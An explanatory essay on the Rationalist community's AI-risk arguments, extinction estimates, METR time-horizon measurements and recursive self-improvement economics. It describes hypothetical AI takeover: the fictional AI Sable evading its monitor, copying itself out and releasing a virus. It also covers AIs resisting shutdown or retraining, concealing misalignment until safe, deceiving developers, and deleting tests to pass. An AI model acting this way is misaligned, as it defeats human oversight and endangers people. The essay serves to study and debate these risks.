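# The Rationalist community's position on AI risk, and criticism of its reasoning about AGI timelines

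## Who are the Rationalists, and what is the dispute about?

The Rationalist community is a loose network of writers and readers that grew up around the website LessWrong, the blog Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its members share an interest in how people reason and where they go wrong. The capital letter distinguishes the community from the philosophical rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz, which is largely unrelated. Many of the best-known Rationalists hold that artificial intelligence may surpass human ability within years and could then kill everyone. Critics mostly dispute the reasoning behind these claims. They question where the dates and probabilities come from and whether any observation could show them to be wrong.

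### From the Singularity Institute to AI 2027

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's central figure, was at first an enthusiast for the technology he now wants to stop. In *Sites*, an online message from 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced a web page that urged readers to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The singularity, an idea he took from the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the point at which minds smarter than ours make the future impossible to foresee. In a later message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled finding Vinge's passage in a library book and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

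In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed MIRI in 2013) with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to the problem of giving such an AI humane values. According to MIRI's history, its leaders had grown pessimistic about their research by 2020, and from 2023 they put much of their effort into warning the public.

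The wider community grew out of Yudkowsky's effort to teach reasoning, which was motivated partly by the worry he already had about AI. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces the community to a mailing list he set up around 2001, where the quality of argument exasperated him. He concluded that he would have to teach people to reason before they could help with AI safety. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there, a long series known as the Sequences, to seed LessWrong.

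Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under that pen name, became one of LessWrong's most popular authors. He started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013, when several prominent writers were leaving the site for their own blogs. He suspended it in 2020 and opened its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, LessWrong declined so far that some users called it dead, until a team led by Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017.

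The newest institution in this line is the AI Futures Project. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a blog post in 2021 predicting the next five years of AI, joined OpenAI a year later and broke with the company in mid-2024. In April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within about three years. Alexander helped with the writing as a part-time volunteer and said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he could take no credit for the forecast. He later thought he had come to look more central than he was, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 412* that he was not an employee or representative of the project and would step back from its blog. He still agreed with its forecasts, apart from some caveats.

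### A method without a doctrine

Rationalists treat belief as a matter of degree. They think a person should put a number on how likely a claim is and update it with Bayes' theorem when evidence comes in. In its simplest form, the theorem multiplies odds. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Explicit numbers also let other people check her *calibration*, or how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely will happen. Bets serve the same purpose, and people who claim more confidence than they have risk losing money. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 423* carries a notice for an exchange where traders can bet real money on AI benchmark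 results.

The arithmetic is undisputed, but the inputs are hard to establish. For a medical test, records of past patients supply both the starting odds and the strength of the evidence. No comparable records exist for superintelligence, so a probability of AI catastrophe rests largely on judgement, even when it is stated precisely.

The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents called themselves effective altruists. The community also has old ties to the AI companies. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that Greg Brockman read Yudkowsky avidly before he co-founded OpenAI, and that Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, was an early follower of the movement. Yudkowsky also introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind to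 Peter Thiel, their first major backer. Sam Altman of OpenAI once said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else."

People who started from the same essays have thus ended up on opposite sides. MIRI wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem, while Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models. No organization admits members or decides what a Rationalist must believe. Even within MIRI, Bourgon writes of "a loose set of intuitions" and says the institute should drop any old belief that turns out to be false. An objection that refutes Yudkowsky's argument may therefore not refute Alexander's or Kokotajlo's. Outsiders' summaries are often wrong for the same reason. Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* that *Harper's* described Rationalists as wanting to throw out every existing way of gaining knowledge and start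 from scratch, after he had emphatically told the magazine's fact-checker that this was untrue.

### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A program that could do both an accountant's job and a chemist's would qualify, but one that can only play chess would not, however well it plays. Writers set different thresholds for AGI, so two people who predict it for the same year may be predicting different events. *Superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

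*Timelines* are forecasts of when AGI or a related milestone will arrive, usually given as probabilities spread over years. In autumn 2023, for example, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI, as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus, would arrive. Bourgon reports a median answer of 9 years, a mean of 14.6 and one outlier at 52.

That *median* is the middle answer in a group. For a single forecaster, the median is the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance, and the *mode* is the single most likely year. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the remaining half thinly over the rest of the century. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" had slipped to 2028, but his mode was still 2027. *AI 2027* kept the earlier year,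 partly, Alexander admitted, because it would have been annoying to change.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years. In *AI 2027*, for example, AI passes human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

*Alignment* means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. A coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests is misaligned in a small way if it does so by deleting them.

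*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The phrase has spread well beyond LessWrong. Bourgon recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking those present for their P(doom). A figure of 10% means little unless the person defines the term, because someone who counts only extinction will give a lower figure than someone who also counts a permanent loss of human control.

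### How METR measures progress

Much of the argument about AGI timelines concerns one graph from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The graph plots each model's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%.

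Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software. It runs each model about eight times on every task. Then it fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

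where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter duration at which the same curve passes through 0.8. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours; it may finish in minutes. It means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours.

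The podcast host Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the horizon doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has doubled every four months since. At the faster rate, it grows eightfold in a year.

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more secure than its individual time horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it may rest on a few attempts or on a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.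 The doubling time could also change if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

The newest models are also difficult to measure because the test has too few tasks that are hard enough for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks and re-estimated 14 models, but by July 2026 the best systems had reached the top of the scale. Wiblin could say only that they often complete work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, its estimated time horizon depends on a handful of hard ones. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, and its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure."

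Equal steps on the graph can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An AI with a long horizon may also still be unable to do a job. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. The tasks are also self-contained, with no back-and-forth with a human, so METR's Thomas Kwa says in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would let an AI replace a worker on a three-year project.

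### AI in late 2026, and the objections

Criticisms from 2023 to 2025 addressed weaker systems than those of November 2026. As late as October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy was calling AI agents "slop"; two months later, Wiblin notes, he said that he had never felt so far behind in his own profession. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The models do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically.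 METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI). The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, instead points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes in real work are far shorter than METR's trend would suggest. Both could be right about the evidence they cite, since a company can speed up the research that is easy to check while the messier work lags.

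Critics make several different complaints. Some doubt that AIs doing AI research would lead to runaway progress, since the need for experiments and computing power may still slow it. Others find the forecasting models, above all the one behind *AI 2027*, too weak to support a date. Some object that nobody can test the case for expecting extinction until it is too late to act on the answer. Others say Rationalists' confidence has grown faster than their evidence has improved. Sceptics also question whether the community's past predictions justify the trust it asks for. And some suspect that a small, close-knit group of similar people has mistaken its members' agreement for evidence that they are right.

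## What do Rationalist writers claim about the danger from AI?

Yudkowsky has argued for nearly two decades that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is close to certain that everyone on Earth will die if any company or government builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. MIRI's *The Problem*, published on its website in February 2025, is a shorter statement of the same argument. Many other Rationalists accept most of the argument's steps, but with less confidence, so they estimate a much lower probability of extinction.

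### The argument for extinction

The argument has five premises:

1. AI will come to exceed human ability by a wide margin.
2. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent AI need not have goals that people would approve of.
3. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power and resist shutdown.
4. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intended.
5. Once a misaligned AI has the upper hand, people cannot correct the mistake.

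MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. In about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A company can also give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the human brain had to fit through the birth canal. MIRI asks readers to imagine, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans and never sleep. They would do almost two centuries of thinking in a week, though MIRI grants that their experiments would not speed up as much.

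The gap in ability makes bad goals so dangerous. Police and courts can usually deal with a person of ordinary ability who has bad aims. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, compares people who hope to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a raid on the cookies. If AI levelled off near the ability of the best human experts, people might keep control even if the rest of the argument were sound.

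Greater intelligence would not by itself give an AI good goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis: in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis rules out the hope, held by MIRI's founders in 2000, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. MIRI points out that an AI can give the approved answers in an ethics test without holding the values behind them. But the thesis only establishes that bad goals are possible. Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), where he gives as one reason for pessimism that values like ours are a tiny fraction of all possible values. This would be nearly decisive if developers picked an AI's values at random, but they train it on human writing and correct it when it behaves badly, so the argument is incomplete without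 a reason to think that this training will fail.

Some of the same things would be useful to AIs with very different goals, just as money is useful to people with very different ambitions. An AI is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and controls more resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person in its way is an obstacle, as a wall would be, and so is anyone who tries to switch the AI off or retrain it. The AI doesn't need feelings for this to happen, because MIRI uses "goal" to mean only that the AI keeps steering the world towards a particular result, as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing for a win whatever its opponent does.

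MIRI expects a superintelligence to cause human extinction because it would be indifferent to people. It might use up the resources they live on, kill them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, or overheat the planet with waste heat from its factories.

This reasoning is weaker for an AI that only answers questions. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky and Soares assume, with little defense, that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without long-term goals. MIRI holds that solving long problems in a surprising world is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and that companies are deliberately building AIs to do this. If a superintelligence that only answered questions were possible, its owner could ask it for cures for diseases while avoiding most of this risk. A less careful company might still build a superintelligence that pursued its own goals.

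Developers cannot simply write the right goal into an AI. They choose a training procedure and a score, and the procedure adjusts a huge neural network until its outputs score well. Nobody can yet inspect the network and reliably tell what goals it has acquired. MIRI distinguishes failures of *outer alignment*, where developers choose a target that leaves out something people care about, from failures of *inner alignment*, where the target is good but the AI pursues something else. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, because choosing a good goal helps little if developers can't put it into the AI.

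The main support for this premise is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but it produced people who crave sweets, use contraception and join monasteries. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the analogy to Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users chatting. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book recounts that a superintelligent Mink might put people in cages and make them chat. It might equally kill them and talk to artificial partners it finds more engaging, or spend eternity reading nonsense strings that happen to trigger its taste for conversation. While still weak, Mink would tell its makers that it only wanted good chats with people.

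Much of Alexander's relative optimism concerns this premise. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that current language models seem surprisingly friendly and already know a great deal about human values. He also cites research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. If bad behaviours are linked in this way, good behaviours may be too, so an AI that learns to be decent in some situations may be decent in others. If he is right, the argument fails at this step even if superintelligence arrives soon.

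In most engineering, people learn from failures, but they would not survive a failure with an AI able to defeat humanity. Testing such an AI beforehand may not help. MIRI compares this to testing whether a candidate for high office would abuse power by giving him power in a board game, where he knows you are watching. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo similarly says that a misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to.

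Without this last premise, misalignment would be serious but repairable. The premise is less certain if weaker AIs fail openly first. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster as frightening as the September 11 attacks, before people lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enough warning to make waiting safe. In their book's central story, an AI called Sable becomes far more capable when its developers run it on all their chips at once. It hides its plans from the AI that monitors it, plants its aims in the version the company sells and gets copies of itself running elsewhere. It then releases a virus that causes cancers, and humanity gives it computing power to find cures until it no longer needs people.

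The story of the AI Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody can know how a real takeover would go. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander still objects that Sable's sudden jump in ability comes from a technique invented for the story. He expects several competing AIs to improve over years, which would give developers some time to catch the early signs of danger.

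### How certain does each step have to be?

The conclusion needs all five premises, so small doubts about each can leave a large doubt about the whole. The chance that all five hold is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each *p* is the chance that a premise holds if the earlier ones do. If each is 90%, the product is 59%. At 80% it is 33%, and at 60% it is 8%. To get above 90%, as MIRI does, someone following this route needs to be about 98% sure of each step. A person can therefore find every premise likelier than not and still think that humanity will probably survive.

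Multiplying the probabilities can also mislead. Each probability should assume that the earlier premises are true, but people easily forget this and multiply figures that are too low. For instance, someone who learns that an AI has acquired the wrong goals and concealed them should raise her estimate of the chance that it will resist correction. The product also covers only this one path to disaster and leaves out others, such as a dictator using an obedient AI to rule permanently.

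The sceptics whom Alexander takes most seriously doubt that disaster is likely, and they also argue that it may be a century away. Superintelligence, they say, may take a long time to build, longer to spread through the economy and longer still to overcome humans' head start. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that it is hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the full disaster within ten years below 5–10%. He gives no calculation. The formula above has no time limit, yet its product is below 5% if each of the five probabilities is under about 55%, which a thoughtful sceptic could believe. Even so, an airline would ground a plane over a far smaller risk, and Alexander thinks the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes of any kind.

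### The range of estimates

Alexander estimates that most people in AI safety put the chance of AI turning catastrophically against humanity at 5%, 15% or 30%, while MIRI puts it at around 95–99%. The table below lists figures that people have stated for themselves. MIRI's comes from *The Problem*, Alexander's from *My AI Opinions* and Kokotajlo's from the July interview. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave his in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

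| Who | Estimate | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | over 90% | human extinction | governments do not respond aggressively and soon |
| Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours | over 50% | people lose control of AI | the present race continues |
| Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours | about 15% | total catastrophe | the US and China carry out his group's plan |
| Lifland, AXRP | under 50% | AI kills all humans | a misaligned AI is already in control |
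| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | 50% | the first AIs that people could not stop want to eliminate humanity | companies do only the safety work that normal commercial incentives reward |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | 20% | the first AIs that people could not stop want to eliminate humanity | companies keep up their present safety work |

Almost no two of these rows describe the same event under the same conditions, so the percentages should not be used to rank the people. Lifland's figure separates an AI takeover from extinction. *AI 2027* has an ending in which AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030, and many of its authors were close to 50% on that question when they wrote it. Lifland told AXRP that AIs in full control could keep people alive using very few resources. They might do this because they cared slightly about humans, or as part of a highly speculative bargain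 with aliens who cared about humans. Lists circulating online put his overall P(doom) at about 35–40%.

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that misaligned AIs take control and a 45% chance that they would then kill everyone. Her P(doom) is 60% if she counts any takeover and 27% if she counts only extinction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, also distinguishes extinction from a bad future. He thinks there is a good chance that humanity survives but has a bad future, for example under AIs that have taken over.

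According to a second-hand report by the consultancy TIMEWELL, Kokotajlo said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that there was a 70% chance of things going horribly wrong. "Horribly wrong" could mean anything from extinction to a small group seizing power permanently.

Estimates differ just as widely outside the community. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 10–25% from Amodei, about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said 10–20% and added that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess." MIRI also quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, a chance of more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no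 time frame.

### Why Alexander's 20% could be 44%

Alexander states his assumptions in enough detail to show how much the definition matters. In Astral Codex Ten he defines the *point of no return* as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to. If they do not eliminate humanity, he sees an additional 30% chance that human potential suffers some other permanent loss. If "want to" means "do", the chance of a permanent disaster is

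0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44

or 44%. The 30% applies only to the 80% of cases in which the AIs do not eliminate humanity, so it adds 24 percentage points.

Alexander gives 20% as his P(doom). Someone with the same beliefs could give 44%, because the usual definition includes permanent disasters short of extinction. The extra 24 points cover AIs that are partly misaligned, regimes with abhorrent values that control obedient AIs, and nuclear war or an engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. Such a war or plague might also kill everyone, so his figure for extinction from any of these causes would be between 20% and 44%. The total rests on the assumption that an AI that wants to eliminate people will do so, which probably makes it slightly too high, since the AI might fail or accept a bargain.

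Alexander's 20% estimate also depends on what he expects people to do. A company could run millions of copies of an AI no more capable than the best human researchers, and he hopes these copies will solve alignment before more dangerous AIs exist. He also sees a 40% chance that the US and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If such a pause removed the danger, his P(doom) would fall to 12% (0.2 × 0.6). He leaves it at 20% because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that are already safer, and because a pause mostly postpones the danger, perhaps for centuries, while his P(doom) has no end date. He admits that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

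### Concern without short timelines

None of the five premises contains a date, and the book's thesis is conditional, though MIRI writes that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median estimate for the time from AGI to the point of no return is ten years. In the scenario he considers most likely, that point comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Kokotajlo expects much faster progress, and his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

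If AGI arrives later, there is more time for alignment research and for AI of a quite different design, either of which could lower the probability of disaster. A later date also makes emergency measures harder to justify now. If a Rationalist forecast proves too early, that mainly weakens the claim that the danger is urgent, and much less the premises about goals and power.

### A halt, a slowdown or more research

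Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty banning further AI progress worldwide. As Astral Codex Ten summarises their proposal, international inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, and individuals without a licence could own only a few, perhaps fewer than ten. The treaty would also forbid research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. Member countries would enforce it by bombing data centres as a last resort, even if the country they targeted threatened nuclear war in return. The ban would last decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares hint that people could use the time to make humans more intelligent and set them to work on AI safety.

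As a first step, MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the necessary hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and planning how a shutdown would happen. These demands are severe because the estimated chance of extinction is so high. A government that put it above 90% would accept almost any sacrifice to avoid extinction, but at 20% it would have to think harder about the risk of nuclear war.

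Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a negotiated slowdown. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, describes the US and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and recommends it, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. Alexander explains the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments trace an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They control new chips at the few factories able to make them. AI then advances under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when it reaches the level of the best human experts and the two countries pause. Vast numbers of these AI systems work on alignment while guards, human monitors and other AIs keep them confined.

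Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it, so that neither could race ahead with years of accumulated computing power.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. Treaties break down, and a country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips might train a dangerous AI after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and methods would eventually let small groups do the same. Delay also leaves the world exposed to other dangers. In *My AI Opinions* he gives what he calls fake numbers for the chance that humanity destroys itself during a 30-year pause: 5% from bioweapons, 5% from nuclear weapons and 5% from social decline.

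Plan A gives itself, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. The AI Futures Project followed it in August with proposals for regulation within the US, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In the 80,000 Hours interview he favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules.

The moderates whom Alexander describes put more weight on alignment research and keeping AI companies honest and transparent, and would wait until the threat is clearer to decide on harsher measures. He estimates that P(doom) is 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. The Argument reports that Yudkowsky objects to waiting and compares the situation to a plane with an even chance of crashing, which you would ground before running tests.

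Alexander supports both the research and campaigning for a pause, though he is nervous about the campaigning because a badly designed pause could give the lead to countries that ignored it. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take more than a few months even with help from expert-level AIs, and that a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the work.

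## Would AI progress run away once machines do the research?

The time available to solve alignment depends partly on how fast AI improves once it takes over AI research. Each generation of AI might build its successor faster than the last did, and going from expert-level AI to superintelligence could then take only months. Or improvements might become so hard to find that even millions of machines working nonstop could only maintain the present pace. Rationalists were arguing about this before LessWrong existed. Economists have since reduced much of the dispute to the value of one number, and in 2026 they began comparing their models with figures from inside the AI companies.

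### From Good to the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it may not, because a cleverer designer may also face a harder design problem. If the problems get harder faster than the designers get cleverer, progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

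Yudkowsky turned Good's idea into a prediction. He popularised the term *recursive self-improvement* and may have coined it. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated the subject at length on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He argued that human scientists build better instruments but still think with the same brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to make further improvements. He expected this loop either to peter out quickly or to explode, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

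Hanson argued that although farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow far faster, no single farm or factory took over the world, because other people copied or bought the new methods. He thought intelligence was mostly a large stock of knowledge and useful tricks, too large for one project to build alone. Still, he thought the economy might one day double every few weeks or months, driven by software copies of human brains. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the gains would stay with one project.

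Hanson was right that AI would advance through many improvements at many firms. No company has kept a long lead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the best openly available AI models are only four months behind the best private ones. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, by researchers at Google, supports Hanson's side more generally, arguing that every earlier explosion of intelligence in human history was social and that the next one will be too.

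Yudkowsky was right that people could build AI without first copying a brain. A fairly general learning method, applied to huge amounts of data, has produced single systems that write code and answer questions about physics and law. Companies are now deliberately handing their research over to these systems, as he expected somebody to do. The prediction that mattered most to both men remains untested because people still direct most of the research.

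The idea has also changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through a whole research operation, including AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. *AI 2027* describes this kind of explosion. Lifland explains on AXRP that the leading company in the story goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, while its Chinese rival, which has stolen one of its models, stays a few months behind. A year is far longer than the hours Yudkowsky described, but it is still very little time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

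### The arithmetic of an explosion

Let *r* be the number of times AI capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that AI twice as capable does twice as much research per month. To double capability again, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as productive. Divide one by the other, and each doubling takes

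2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | all further doublings fit into about 41 months |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 | progress keeps slowing |

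When *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. Nothing real can double forever, and Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI runs into physical limits, so the practical question is how many doublings happen before then.

The formula also makes Yudkowsky's choice between petering out and exploding less stark. Only an *r* of exactly 1 gives steady growth, but values close to 1 give nearly steady growth for a long time. If *r* is 1.1, each doubling of capability takes 94% as long as the last, so the pace of progress doubles only after 11 doublings, and people would see the acceleration coming.

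Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, high enough for progress to run away. But the 90% ranges are very wide, at about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last.

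Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate what would happen if AI did all the research and nothing else held progress back. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take five weeks.

That 76% is lower than the 82% the formula above gives with the same average *r* of about 1.4. Under the formula, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The results differ because Chan and colleagues use an estimate in which twice as many researchers produce about 2.6 times as much progress. This is surprising, since they also say that extra researchers duplicate one another's work and that valuable research is hard to split up. The estimate may be this high because computing power was growing in the same years and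 some of its effects were credited to researchers. The six-month difference matters little compared with the uncertainty about whether *r* is above 1, but if researchers' contribution is overestimated, *r* probably is too.

### Chips, experiments and time

In the formula, doubling the thinking doubles the research. But people who do AI research spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest to experiments. A company that suddenly gained a million machine researchers would have to share the same chips among them.

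Whether this would prevent an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. However, researchers can already predict some results for large AI systems from very small ones. Better methods of prediction might let them rely on small experiments, though nobody knows how far this can go.

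Past estimates of *r* are also hard to separate from the growth in computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly outperforms older designs when there is a lot of computing power, but the gains are fairly small when there is little. If companies stopped adding chips, many future discoveries might also bring only small gains. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the available chips limit how much better algorithms can help. Once algorithms reach that limit, AI capability stops rising, even if the AI researchers keep producing new ideas.

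A few neglected tasks could hold up the rest. Suppose an AI system has two necessary processes that each use half its computing power. If automated researchers make one of them need almost no computing power but can't improve the other, the system becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining part.

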